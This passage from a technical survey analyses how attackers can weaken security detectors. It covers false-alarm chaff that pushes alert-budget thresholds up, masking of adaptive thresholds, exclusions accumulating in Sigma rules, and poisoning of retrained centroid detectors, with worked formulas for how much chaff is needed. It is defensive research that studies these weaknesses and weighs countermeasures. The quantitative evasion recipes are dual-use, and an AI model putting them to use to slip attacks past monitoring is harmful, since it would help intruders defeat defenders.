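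A defender can also let an alert budget set the threshold. Ho (2017) presented a detector for deceptive emails at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that ranks emails and passes only the most suspicious to the security team. With a budget of ten alerts a day, it found 17 of 19 known attacks. SecurityWeek reports that the laboratory's data contained over 250,000 emails a day, so without a budget, a false alarm on even 1% of them would mean more than 2,500 alerts a day. But if the ranking covers a single day, ten chaff emails that rank above a real attack are enough to keep it from reaching the team.

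Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017), in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, calculate the threshold from the alert budget. Their detectors give each event a p-value, the probability that normal traffic would produce something at least as unusual. If the defender can examine *M* alerts out of *N* events, the detector raises an alert when the p-value is at most *M*/*N*. An adaptive version replaces *N* with the number of events in the previous minute.

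The adaptive cut-off depends on how many events arrive, not on their scores, so an attacker can move it with any harmless traffic and doesn't need false alarms. Bridges and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method could force the cut-off to zero by flooding the network during the attack. They propose a separate detector that monitors traffic volume and works at a fixed rate, so the flood can't distort it.

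### A worked example

In this illustration, a detector scores 100,000 benign events a day, and the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Attack scores have mean 4 and the same standard deviation. The defender can examine 1,000 alerts a day, so the defender sets the threshold at 2.33, which 1% of benign events exceed. About 95% of attacks also exceed it.

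An attacker now adds chaff that scores like the planned attack. The defender sees the number of alerts climb and raises the threshold until the count is back at 1,000.

| Chaff events a day | Alerts a day at the old threshold | New threshold | Detection rate at the new threshold |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2.33 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1,950 | 2.97 | 85% |
| 2,000 | 2,900 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 5,800 | 4.8 | 20% |
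| 10,000 | 10,500 | 5.3 | 10% |

The rule behind the last column is short. Let *B* be the alert budget, *N* the number of benign events, *C* the number of chaff events and *t* the new threshold. Let *b*(*t*) be the share of benign events above the threshold and *d*(*t*) the detection rate. Because the chaff scores like the attack, the same share *d*(*t*) of it raises an alert. The defender raises *t* until

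*N*·*b*(*t*) + *C*·*d*(*t*) = *B*, which gives *d*(*t*) = (*B* − *N*·*b*(*t*)) / *C*.

The term *N*·*b*(*t*) is the number of benign events that still raise an alert. It falls from 1,000 at the old threshold to about 150 at 2.97 and to 3 at 4.0. From 4.0 on, the term is negligible, and the detection rate is about *B*/*C*, the budget divided by the number of chaff events. Since the term can't be negative, *B*/*C* is also the maximum detection rate.

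The rule also holds for distributions other than the bell curves used in the example. It assumes that chaff and attacks have the same distribution of scores, that real attacks are too rare to affect the total, that the defender responds only by raising the threshold, and that the chaff continues while the defender does so. The amount of chaff needed doesn't depend on the volume of benign traffic, so an attacker needs no more of it against a network with ten times as many events and the same budget. In the example, 2,000 chaff events add just 2% to the traffic.

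However, the detection rate applies to single events, and an intrusion usually consists of several. If an intruder causes five events with independent scores, at least one raises an alert 97% of the time when the detection rate is 50%, and 67% of the time when it is 20%. An attacker needs about 7,700 chaff events a day for an even chance of raising no alert over five events. That is still not many for an automated sender, but it is nearly eight times what the defender can examine.

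### Changing the assumptions

When a defender responds to chaff by raising a threshold, only the chaff's score matters, so it need not otherwise resemble the attack. If the 2,000 chaff events have a mean score of 6, the threshold rises to about 6 and the detection rate drops to about 2%. With a mean of 3, the threshold rises only to 3.1, and the detector still catches 81%. An attacker therefore does best with chaff that scores higher than the real attack. Grobman suggested making the chaff resemble the planned attack, which matters if the defender writes an exclusion instead, because the attack must then meet the exclusion's condition. Separate thresholds, like those that Bilal and colleagues set for each connection, limit the damage because chaff on one connection doesn't raise the thresholds on the others.

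If the defender can examine 2,000 alerts a day, 2,000 chaff events raise the threshold only to 2.8, and detection stays at 88%. *Hopper* shows the same effect of a larger alert budget without chaff. Its scoring method caught 171 of 180 attacks, all but one of them simulated, with five alerts a day, and caught them all with eleven. But the attacker in the example can bring detection back down to 50% by roughly doubling the chaff, and sending another 2,000 harmless events surely takes less work than examining another 1,000 alerts.

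For a defender who can examine only 1,000 alerts, raising the threshold is a sensible reaction while the chaff lasts. It finds 50% of attack events, whereas leaving the threshold at 2.33 and examining a random 1,000 of the 2,900 alerts finds only 33%. A better option is to leave the threshold at 2.33 and examine the 1,000 highest-scoring alerts. This finds the same 50% and keeps a record of the rest, so the defender can go back to the unread alerts. Because the threshold hasn't changed, the detector is as sensitive as before once the chaff stops.

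The chaff's effect depends heavily on its timing. If it ends before the defender recalibrates, and the defender uses only recent data, the threshold and detection rate stay the same. If the defender uses 30 days of data and the attacker sent 2,000 chaff events a day on ten of them, the threshold rises to about 2.66 and detection falls only to 91%.

Stopping the chaff after the recalibration is also risky for the attacker. With the threshold at 4.0 and no chaff, the detector raises about three alerts a day, down from 1,000, and a security team should notice the drop. To prevent this, the attacker has to keep sending chaff until the real attack, which gives the defender more time to find the source.

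The team may not lower the threshold again afterwards. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) models a defender who is penalized for every threshold change, as well as for false alarms and undetected attacks, and an attacker who chooses when to strike. The attacker in this model does not trigger false alarms on purpose, but the penalty for each change would give a defender some reason to leave a raised threshold in place.

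### The cost of a frozen threshold

If the defender never recalibrates, the threshold in the example stays at 2.33 and the detection rate at 95%, whatever the attacker sends. But benign events change too, which can raise the false alarm rate. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) tested detectors that flag inputs unlike their training data. Thresholds set on the training data were meant to cause false alarms on 10% of normal inputs, but caused them on 19.4%. In the worked example, false alarms would double to 2,000 a day if benign scores spread just 13% more widely.

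Balachandran's data were images, texts and scanned documents, so the exact figure may not carry over to security. But it illustrates why defenders rarely keep a threshold fixed. They eventually have to recalibrate for reasons unrelated to an attack, and an attacker can arrange for chaff to be in the data when they do.

The defender might hope to recognize the chaff and correct for it, but Balachandran proves a limit on this. Suppose the defender wants false alarms on at most a share *α* of normal events and has only unlabeled data. Then the scores shift upward. Normal behavior may have drifted, or an outsider may have contributed a share *π* of the events, with scores like those of the most unusual normal ones. Both explanations can produce exactly the same data, so the defender has to choose the same threshold in both cases. If that threshold keeps false alarms within *α* under the innocent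 explanation, then under the other one it catches at most

*α* / (*π* + *α*(1 − *π*))

of the outsider's events. With *α* at 10%, the limit is 69% when the outsider supplies 5% of events and 53% when the share is 10%. This is the same kind of division as in the worked example. The share *α* acts as the budget, and the denominator counts the outsider's events plus the normal events that compete with them for it.

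Correct labels remove the limit in Balachandran's proof, where the outsider's events are real attacks, but they help much less against chaff. An analyst who examines a chaff event will correctly label it harmless, and that label supports raising the threshold. To resist the change, the analyst would have to ask who sent the event and why.

### Masking: when the detector adjusts itself

When a detector updates its own threshold, an attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to loosen it. The detector can then miss a later attack, an error statisticians call masking. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* explains that one anomaly masks another if the second would stand out on its own but doesn't in the presence of the first. This can happen when a cluster of unusual values pulls the estimated mean toward itself and increases the estimated spread, which widens the range that counts as normal.

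Take as an illustration a detector that alerts on any value more than three standard deviations above the mean of recent values. Normal values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the threshold starts at 3. An attacker supplies a share *p* of all values and places them at *v*, just below the threshold, where they raise no alert. The mean becomes *pv* and the variance (1 − *p*)(1 + *pv*²), so the new threshold is

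*pv* + 3·√((1 − *p*)(1 + *pv*²)).

With *p* at 5% and *v* just under 3, the threshold rises to about 3.67. The attacker then moves the planted values to just under the new threshold and repeats the process. The threshold stops rising when it equals *v*, at 3/√(1 − 10*p*). An attacker who supplies 1% of the values can raise the threshold only to 3.16, and one who supplies 5% can raise it to 4.24. At 10% the formula has no solution, and the attacker can raise the threshold to any level given enough rounds.

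An attacker can raise a threshold based on a moving mean and spread without triggering alerts, but raising one set at a rolling quantile takes actual false alarms. If the attacker adds values below a 99% quantile, the values above it become a smaller share of the total, and the threshold moves slightly down. To raise it, the attacker must send values above it, and those trigger alerts. Few are needed, though, because once the attacker's high-scoring events make up more than 1% of all events, they alone determine where the 99% quantile lies.

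Some detectors, such as the SPOT method described in the survey, leave flagged values out of their updates. SPOT estimates how extreme values are distributed and flags anything beyond a computed limit. High values below the limit still affect it. False alarms set off by an attacker would therefore not change the limit unless a person stepped in, but planted values just below the limit could still raise it.

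The survey also covers a method that does the opposite and learns from its own alarms. If anomalies of about the same size occur often enough, the detector treats later ones as normal, on the assumption that real anomalies are rare. Because this recalibration is automatic, an attacker could repeat a harmless anomaly until the detector accepts it, then launch an attack of the same size. The survey warns that attackers can easily mislead this step, but it reports no experiment testing the attack.

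Planted values can also have the reverse effect, called swamping: they pull the mean so far away that ordinary events look abnormal. In principle, an attacker could use swamping to make other people's traffic raise the false alarms. Blocking the senders of that traffic would then only hurt legitimate users.

### What experiments have measured

Direct measurements of attacks on adaptive thresholds are scarce, and the most relevant one was accidental. Bridges and colleagues tested their budget formula on artificial network traffic, with a budget of one alert a minute. Their 2,492 detectors produced about 1.57 million scores in 337 minutes. They added an attack by merging a recording of it into a recording of ordinary activity, which nearly doubled the traffic during the attack.

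With a fixed cut-off, 0.40% of the events in the attack recording raised an alert, compared with 0.21% with the adaptive cut-off. The share of alerts that pointed to the attack recording also fell, from 86% to 32%. Bridges and colleagues attribute this second drop to how they combined the recordings, and the number is worthless as an estimate of everyday performance. But the combined recordings resemble a case they warn about elsewhere in the paper, in which an attack arrives with a lot of extra traffic. Doubling the traffic volume halves the cut-off, and the detection rate for the attack recording fell by about half.

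The stricter cut-off did not hide the attack, because the intruder began with an obvious port scan that still set off nearly 50 alerts. The percentages are low partly because the attack recording includes about twenty minutes of traffic from before the attack began. The experiment supports the claim that extra traffic makes this kind of threshold less sensitive, but it provides little evidence about whether a careful intruder could exploit that.

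Most research on poisoning has examined attacks on the model rather than the threshold. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), for instance, studies a detector that updates its entire model of normal traffic as new data arrives, and proposes stopping the updates if false alarms exceed a limit. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) contaminates the training data of several detectors but keeps the data used to set their thresholds clean, and acknowledges that this may be optimistic.

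*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) varies the threshold as a defense and finds that a lower threshold reduces the effect of poisoning. However, a defender who is busy with false alarms has a strong incentive to raise it.

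## What analysts do about rules that keep raising false alarms

Many detectors are rules that either match an event or don't. They have no threshold to raise, so a defender who wants fewer alerts from a rule has to rewrite it, switch it off or add an exclusion.

One example comes from Sigma, a public collection of detection rules that many organizations use. The rule raises an alert when somebody deletes or disables an important scheduled task in Windows, such as one belonging to the built-in antivirus program. But the antivirus program removes and restores its own tasks when it upgrades, and each upgrade set off an alert. In December 2022 one of the people who maintain Sigma added an exclusion. In simplified form, the rule changed from

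alert if (someone deletes or disables an important task)

to

alert if (someone deletes or disables an important task) and not (the account belongs to a machine).

This stopped the false alarms, but the rule now also misses an intruder who acts through a machine's own account.

Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, use this example to explain why an exclusion is the easiest response. Maintainers rarely have the authority to remove the software that causes the noise. A more precise rule takes time to write and test, and sometimes the log contains nothing that separates the harmless case from the harmful one. Lowering the alert's severity doesn't reduce the number of alerts, and deleting the rule means losing everything it detects. An exclusion takes a few lines and leaves the rest of the rule working.

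### The pressure to reduce alerts

From 2018 to 2022, the supercomputing facility that Yang and colleagues studied received 24,000 to 134,000 network alerts a day. At least 27% came from attacks that failed. Another 49% were benign triggers, which analysts may be inclined to exclude because they can name the legitimate activity behind them. But the network alerts also missed four of the eleven successful attacks in that period, so the team had reason to worry about loosening its rules.

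Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* reports a survey by the security vendor Vectra, in which 81% of staff at security operations centers spent at least two hours a day sorting through alerts. According to the survey, they ignore 62% of them. Vectra sells detection tools, so it has a commercial interest in such figures.

Analysts can receive a flood of alerts without anyone loosening the detector. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed 18 managers and analysts and found that the two groups often disagreed about their center's problems. According to Yang and colleagues, the participants were surprisingly unconcerned about false positives. One possible reason is that most supposed false positives are benign triggers, as Alahmadi and colleagues later found, and analysts may ignore those. Ignoring an alert leaves the detector unchanged, so this habit doesn't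 support the second premise.

For *Alert Alchemy* (2023), Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues interviewed 17 professionals who write or manage rules for network intrusion detectors. These professionals mostly judged a rule after putting it into use, by how many alerts and false positives it produced. Most of their criteria were meant to keep analysts' workload manageable rather than to improve detection, and they had barely any process for learning from missed attacks. An attacker who makes a rule raise many false alarms therefore makes it look bad on the measures its owners watch most closely. If they respond by making the rule less sensitive, they may never learn which attacks it misses as a result.

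### Nine years of exclusions

Dhananjeyan and U used the revision history of Sigma from December 2016 to April 2026 to measure how often people loosen rules, which interviews can't show. They used the histories of 4,204 rules prepared by Long and Evans (2026) in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*. Maintainers had changed the detection logic of 2,355 of these rules, in 8,234 revisions.

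Dhananjeyan and U wrote a fixed test that compares each version of a rule with the next. It counts a revision as an added exclusion if the rule's exclusions grew and the conditions that select suspicious events did not. The second requirement exists because a maintainer who extends a rule to a new kind of event may need an exclusion to make the extension usable, and the extended rule still detects more than before.

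The test also counts values added to an existing list. One rule alerts when a program reads the memory where Windows keeps login credentials, unless that program is on a list of allowed programs. A maintainer added a program to the list, and the rule stopped alerting on it. Such additions made up 31% of the total, and comparing only the rules' structure would miss them.

By this test, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower than they began and 37 ended up wider. Only 524 rules gained exclusions, fewer than a quarter of those whose logic changed. An attacker can't assume that a particular rule will get an exclusion, although many of the rules that didn't get one may never have been noisy enough to need it.

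To validate the test, one of the two researchers labeled 120 revisions by hand and couldn't decide on 27 of them. The test had counted 58 of the remaining revisions as added exclusions, and the labels confirmed 48 of those (83%). The researchers also estimate that the test finds about 91% of all added exclusions. The person who labeled the revisions also developed the test and discussed 15 of the revisions with an AI assistant, so an independent check would be useful. But even if 17% of the additions were errors and every withdrawal was real, additions would still outnumber withdrawals by about 4.5 to 1.

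The maintainers' notes are better evidence of motive. Terms such as "false positive" and "noisy" appeared in 30.9% of the notes that could be matched to added exclusions, compared with 3.0% for revisions that the test counted as neither additions nor withdrawals. The test didn't use these notes. Many notes are too short to give a reason, so false alarms probably prompted more than 30.9% of the exclusions. This is good evidence for the second premise, at least for ordinary noise.

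### How long an exclusion lasts

The fourth premise requires that nobody reverses the change before the attack. Dhananjeyan and U could track 1,584 exclusions, and maintainers had removed only 203 of them by the end of the record. Because some of the others were still new, they used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They estimated that 89.9% of exclusions were still in force after one year and 86.7% after three. If anything, these figures are slightly low, because the calculation can count the removal of another exclusion from the same rule as the removal of the tracked one.

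One rule alerts when a program loads a component for managing Windows backup copies. Backup software does this routinely, and ransomware does it just before encrypting files. Maintainers have added 27 exclusions to the rule. Of these, 24 remain, and they only changed the spelling of the other three. In October 2022 a maintainer excluded every program in the standard folders for installed software, and this exclusion was still there three and a half years later. A comment in the rule tells users to replace it with the specific programs they use.

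Dhananjeyan and U suggest that exclusions last because people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion stops the alert that would have prompted the review. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. They checked whether maintainers removed an exclusion sooner when its rule was the only one covering an attack technique, and found no significant difference. That comparison is weak, because only 71 exclusions were on such rules and maintainers removed eight of them.

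### Rules that never settle

Long and Evans's own results seem to suggest the opposite. They examined 6,859 rules from Sigma and a collection run by the software company Splunk, and had GPT-5 infer the purpose of each change. Of the rules whose logic changed, 29.8% in Sigma and 26.2% in Splunk's collection alternated between changes meant to catch more attacks and changes meant to reduce false alarms. In Sigma, 344 rules changed direction at least twice, and 58% of those were still alternating when the record ended. A separate comparison of the rules' structure largely confirmed GPT-5's account of what had changed, but couldn't confirm the reasons for the changes.

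After a change meant to reduce false alarms, the next change meant to catch more attacks typically came 74 days later in Sigma and 68 days later in Splunk's collection. A recalibration attacker would have about ten weeks to strike if the later change reversed the earlier one, but a maintainer can also make a rule catch more by adding something new to detect and leaving its existing exclusions in place. For example, one Sigma rule looks for renamed copies of legitimate tools that intruders like to use. Its maintainers repeatedly added a tool to the rule along with an exclusion for that tool under its normal name, so each of these changes increased both what the rule detected and the number of exclusions.

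Some maintainers narrow a rule and later broaden it again. Splunk's collection has a rule for new administrator accounts that looks for two events, an account being created and that account being added to the administrators' group. The broad version alerted if either event occurred, while the narrow version required both. The maintainers went from the broad version to the narrow one and back in three consecutive revisions, then tried a mixture of the two about 13 months later. An attacker who relied on the narrow version would have had to act before the maintainers restored the broad one.

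### Who can meet an exclusion

An exclusion helps an attacker only if the attack can meet the exclusion's condition. Dhananjeyan and U examined 5,336 filenames and folder paths in the exclusions. A program with no special privileges could match 64.1% of them, in most cases just by having the right filename. For another 33.0%, an attacker would first have to obtain permission to write to a protected system folder.

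The 64.1% probably overstates how many exclusions are open to anyone. Dhananjeyan and U classified each filename or path separately, but an exclusion can combine it with other conditions. In the backup example, some exclusions match a bare filename but also require the program to be in the Windows folder. They studied only the text of the rules, so they did not observe any attacker using an exclusion.

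As evidence that such gaps are exploitable, Dhananjeyan and U cite *You Cannot Escape Me* (2023), in which Uetz, Herzog and colleagues tried to evade 292 Sigma rules. They fully evaded 110 and partly evaded another 19, but they did so by rewording commands, for example by reordering options or using a longer name for the same option, and not by meeting exclusions. Uetz and colleagues developed the evasions on a Windows 10 system, not in a live enterprise network as Dhananjeyan and U write. They used four weeks of a large company's logs to test their own detector, which compares events with both the rules and known harmless activity. It caught 70% of the evasions without a false alarm, but this result doesn't show whether it would also catch attacks that pass through an exclusion.

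These results also make the recalibration attack look less worthwhile. If rewording a command evades more than a third of the rules, few attackers will spend weeks causing false alarms. An attacker can also read the exclusions already in Sigma and use one. The recalibration attack makes more sense against private rules, or where the attacker can't easily vary the attack.

### An exclusion compared with a higher threshold

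An exclusion and a higher threshold weaken a detector in different ways. Suppose a detector catches a share *d* of attacks, and the defender adds an exclusion whose condition is met by a share *q* of the attacks it would have caught. The detection rate falls to

*d*·(1 − *q*).

If *d* is 95% and *q* is 1%, the new detection rate is about 94%, only slightly lower against attackers in general. But for an attacker who knows the condition and can always meet it, *q* is 100% and the detection rate is zero. In the earlier threshold example, by contrast, 2,000 chaff events a day cut detection to 50% for every attacker with similar scores, including the one who sent the chaff.

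An exclusion also lets the attacker stop sending chaff without the telltale drop in alerts that follows a raised threshold, because the exclusion has already stopped the chaff's alerts. The attacker can wait for months and, judging by the figures from Sigma, the exclusion will probably still be there.

Attackers have difficulty getting the exclusion they want because the defender chooses its condition. The attacker may want an exclusion based on a filename, but the analyst may choose the sender's address or a protected folder. The target conditioning attack from 2001 assumes that the filter will cover the later attack. An attacker who wants a higher threshold doesn't have this problem, because any chaff with a high enough score will work.

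### Ordinary noise and deliberate noise

As far as anyone knows, all of this evidence concerns ordinary false alarms. No published study appears to have measured whether analysts loosen a detector in response to false alarms that an attacker caused. The closest evidence comes from Microsoft and Kaspersky, which changed their detectors but also investigated and found that somebody had tampered with the files.

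Whether an analyst can trace false alarms to a legitimate cause could matter a lot. When an antivirus upgrade causes them, an analyst can find the upgrade, confirm that it is legitimate and write an exclusion for it. An attacker's chaff has no such explanation unless the attacker fakes one or gets legitimate software to cause the alarms. An analyst who finds no explanation may keep investigating or block the sender, but a tired analyst may accept the first harmless explanation that seems to fit.

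Unlike a company's analysts, Sigma's maintainers respond to reports from many organizations, so false alarms at a single company may never reach them. The company's own analysts would then decide what to do, and companies rarely let researchers see their rules. But if an attacker did get an exclusion into Sigma, every organization that uses the updated rule would inherit it, and Dhananjeyan and U believe that few read the changes.

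A fairly simple experiment could test the second premise directly. Researchers would give two groups of analysts the same rules and the same number of false alarms, caused by ordinary software for one group and by a simulated attacker for the other. The analysts would be free to edit the rules, and the researchers would then launch the same attack against both groups. If the analysts facing the simulated attacker rarely loosened the rules, that would be evidence against the premise. If they loosened them as often as the other group, the experiment would also show how often their changes let the later attack through.

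### Attention overload

*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) formally models plain flooding, which leaves the detector unchanged, and calls it an informational denial-of-service attack. It calls the attacks that serve mainly to set off alerts "feints". In one example, an attacker repeatedly tries to log in to a database with wrong passwords while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The operators are too busy with the login alerts to respond to the temperature alert in time.

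Huang and Zhu built a mathematical model of this situation for industrial control systems. Feints and real attacks arrive at random intervals, and the type and target of each one affect the probabilities for the next. Each alert has a category label, such as how critical it is, but the operator can't reliably tell from the label whether the attack is a feint. The operator's performance depends on expertise, stress and efficiency. The model draws on the Yerkes–Dodson law, a psychological finding that moderate stress improves performance but too much makes it worse.

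The proposed defense, also called RADAMS, makes some categories of alert less noticeable so that operators have time to finish inspecting the others. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to learn which categories to play down. In simulations, this reduced the risk from such attacks by up to 20% compared with default alert handling. The most destructive simulated attacks could also take more resources than they were worth to the attacker. No human operators took part, so the 20% figure depends on how well the model describes real people.

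The model doesn't cover recalibration, because it treats the rules that generate alerts as fixed, but overload and recalibration can occur together. An overloaded team has more reason to add exclusions and less time to check them. RADAMS may also create a similar weakness, because it learns from the results of operators' inspections. If an attacker sends enough feints in one category, the system might learn to give that category lower priority, and a later real attack with the same label would get less attention.

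## Retraining on examples the attacker supplied

Retraining a model on past false alarms creates a feedback loop. When an analyst marks an alert as false, the system stores the event as a harmless example, and the next version of the model learns to accept similar events.

Retraining a detector on alerts that analysts have labeled lets outsiders add examples to its training data. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning when the analysts' labels for the planted examples are correct. A defender who searches the training data for wrong labels won't find any.

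How much the chaff changes the model depends on how the model learns. The change is easiest to calculate for a detector that consists of only a center and a radius.

### Moving the center without raising an alert

This detector treats each event as a point. A web request, for instance, becomes a list of how often each three-byte sequence occurs in it. The detector takes the mean of *n* harmless points as its center and raises an alert on any event farther from the center than a fixed radius *r*. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) says that the method is popular in intrusion detection because it needs little computation.

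Suppose *n* is 1,000 and the planned attack lies 4*r* from the center. The detector will accept the attack once the center has moved 3*r* toward it. Suppose also that the attacker knows the model and its data, and that no other new events arrive. This assumption favors the attacker, and a later calculation omits it.

In the silent version of the attack, the detector learns only from events it accepts, so a planted point can lie at most *r* from the current center. The best place for it is at the edge of that range, in the direction of the planned attack. The point's effect depends on how the detector treats old data.

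Some detectors average old data out. For each new point, they remove one average point's worth of old data, so the total stays at *n*. Every planted point then moves the center by *r*/*n*, and *i* points move it by

*r*·*i*/*n*.

A shift of 3*r* takes 3,000 points. If the detector keeps all its data instead, each new point counts for less than the one before. The first moves the center by *r*/(*n* + 1), the next by *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on, which adds up to about

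*r*·ln(1 + *i*/*n*).

Setting this equal to 3*r* gives *i* = *n*·(e³ − 1), or about 19,000 points.

Kloft and Laskov prove both results and credit Nelson and Joseph with the logarithmic one, from 2006. The 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues gives the same minimum for a detector that keeps all its data. The attacker's effort then grows exponentially with the distance, but the detector also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate change, which defeats the purpose of retraining it. For detectors that discard old data, the effort grows only in proportion to the distance, and Kloft and Laskov conclude that this "cannot be considered secure".

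These numbers assume that the detector retrains after every event. If it retrains in batches, a silent attacker also needs patience. All the planted points in a batch lie within *r* of the old center, so one retraining can't move the center by a full *r*, and a shift of 3*r* takes at least four retrainings. With *T* retrainings and all data kept, extending the 2006 analysis gives a minimum of

*n*·((1 − 3/*T*)^(−*T*) − 1)

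planted points. That is 255,000 points for four retrainings, about 34,000 for ten and about 23,000 for thirty. An attacker who can wait therefore needs far fewer points. Gradual poisoning of this kind has the nickname "boiling frog", after the fable of a frog that stays in water while somebody slowly heats it.

### Moving the center with false alarms

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, a longer paper by Kloft and Laskov, notes that it makes sense for an attacker to send only points inside the radius, since the detector discards all others. With the feedback loop, however, a flagged event also affects the center if an analyst confirms it as harmless, no matter how far away it was.

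Kloft and Laskov explicitly exclude false-alarm attacks from their analysis. The numbers for this version of the attack are therefore calculated from their model and have no experimental support.

Let the attacker place all the chaff at 4*r* from the original center, exactly where the planned attack will lie. If the detector keeps all its data, the center after *i* chaff events is at

4*r*·*i*/(*n* + *i*),

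which reaches 3*r* when *i* is 3,000. If old data average out, each chaff event closes 1/*n* of the remaining gap between the center and the chaff. The gap has to shrink from 4*r* to *r*, which takes *n*·ln 4, or about 1,390 events.

The same reasoning works for any distance. If the center has to move by *D* radii, the attacker needs the following number of points:

| | Old data averaged out | All data kept |
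|---|---:|---:|
| Silent, any *D* | *n*·*D* | *n*·(e^*D* − 1) |
| Silent, *D* = 3 | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| Loud, any *D* | *n*·ln(1 + *D*) | *n*·*D* |
| Loud, *D* = 3 | 1,390 | 3,000 |

The attacker can also place the chaff farther out than the planned attack. At 33*r*, 100 chaff events can move the center by 3*r* even if the detector keeps all its data. At 3,003*r*, one event is enough. Without the feedback loop, a planted point can pull the center only if it lies within *r* of the center. Confirming false alarms removes that limit and lets all the chaff enter the training data at once, so the attacker doesn't need several retrainings.

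The drawback for the attacker is that practically every one of the 1,390 events raises an alert that somebody has to examine, because chaff at 4*r* stays outside the radius until the center has moved the full 3*r*. An officer who examines 100 alerts a day would spend two weeks on nothing else. The attack becomes much easier if the team closes similar alerts as a group, since one decision can then add hundreds of events to the training data. It also becomes easier if the defender gives reviewed examples extra weight because they are scarce and somebody has checked them. If each counted ten times, the attacker would need only about a tenth as many.

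The attacker must also find harmless events in the right place. Chaff that sits exactly where the attack will lie must match it in every feature the detector measures. This isn't strictly necessary against a detector based on a mean, because two kinds of chaff on opposite sides of the planned attack have the same effect on the center as chaff placed between them. The way the detector represents events also affects how far out the chaff can lie. For example, Kloft and Laskov scale all requests to the same length, which rules out a request thousands of radii away.

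Taking a mean gives the defender some protection, because old data limit how far new points can move the center. A detector might instead raise an alert when no stored harmless example lies within *r* of the event. If the planned attack lies 4*r* from the nearest example, a silent attacker needs three planted points, at *r*, 2*r* and 3*r*, each accepted because of the one before, while a loud attacker needs only one confirmed false alarm next to the planned attack. The analyst would see a single odd alert, correctly decide that it was harmless, and have no reason to think about it again.

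### Ordinary traffic pulls the center back

In practice, ordinary events keep arriving and pull the center back toward its old position. Suppose the attacker supplies a share *ν* of the events and old data average out. In the silent attack, each planted point pulls with a force of *r*, and each ordinary event pulls back in proportion to how far the center has already moved. The two balance when the center has moved by

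*r*·*ν*/(1 − *ν*).

If the attacker supplies 5% of the traffic, the center moves no more than about 0.053*r*, however long the attack continues. To move it by 3*r*, the attacker would have to supply 75% of all traffic.

Even then, the attack would be hard to miss on a live network. If ordinary events lie within *r* of the original center, they lie at least 2*r* from a center that has moved by 3*r*, so the detector would raise an alert on every one of them. The 3*r* example is still useful for comparing the silent and loud versions.

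Real attacks seem to need much smaller shifts. Kloft and Laskov took 2,950 ordinary requests to a web server at a German research institute and 69 attack requests made with 20 known exploits. They trained the detector on 1,000 of the ordinary requests and set the radius so that 0.1% of ordinary requests would raise an alert. The typical request for each exploit lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary.

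Kloft and Laskov tested a detector that makes room for each new point by deleting the stored point most similar to it. An attacker who controlled all the new traffic succeeded with every exploit after replacing at most 35% of the original data. In simulations, the center moved at a steady rate, and faster when the data had more dimensions, although Kloft and Laskov had expected this deletion rule to make poisoning harder by preserving variety in the data.

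They also calculated that an attacker would need between 5% and 15% of the traffic, depending on the exploit, when ordinary requests keep arriving. For a flaw in Microsoft's web server, the formula gave 15.2%. In a simulation, the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. The simple formula predicted this result well, but the simulated attacker knew the model and its training data, and the detector is much simpler than most that companies use today.

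At these short distances, the loud attack has little advantage if the chaff lies in the same place as the planned attack. A silent attacker needs 180 points to move the center by 0.18*r* when old data average out and no ordinary events arrive. A loud attacker needs 166, and using 14 fewer points hardly justifies raising 166 alerts.

The loud attack has an advantage when the attacker supplies only a small share of the traffic. With 5%, the silent attack stops at 0.053*r*, short of the 0.18*r* it needs. If the attacker can send harmless events that lie 4*r* out, and analysts confirm them as harmless, the center drifts toward the average of all events, which is 5% of 4*r*, or 0.2*r*. It passes 0.18*r* after about 2,300 events, about 115 of them chaff. The feedback loop can therefore let an attacker succeed with about 115 false alarms where the silent attack would fail regardless of effort, provided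 that harmless events exist that far out.

However, the same feedback loop can slow a silent attack. As the attack moves the center, some ordinary events fall outside the radius. If analysts confirm these events as false alarms and the system learns them, they keep pulling the center back. If the detector discards them instead, they stop pulling and the attack speeds up. A defender who switched off the loop to stop loud attacks would lose this benefit.

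Kloft and Laskov's longer paper proposes a limit on false alarms. If more than a set share of ordinary events raise an alert, the detector returns to an earlier, safe state. With a limit of 1%, a silent attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic can move the center by at most 0.063*r*. A loud attacker whose chaff made up 5% of the traffic would exceed the limit almost immediately if the defender counted confirmed chaff as false alarms. But then anyone who can cause false alarms can force the detector back to its earlier state at will and prevent it from adapting to legitimate changes.

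The radius is another weak point. Both papers keep it fixed in their mathematics, but the longer paper notes that people usually tune it by hand after looking at false alarms. Enlarging the radius by 18% in response to chaff would let in the typical request for each of the 20 exploits at once, without any retraining. A defender with a center-and-radius detector should probably worry more about an enlarged radius than about a shifted center.

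### False alarms in a spam filter's training data

Many detectors learn from examples of both harmless and malicious events. For example, the spam filter SpamBayes gives each word a score approximating the probability that a message containing it is spam, then combines the scores of all the words in a message.

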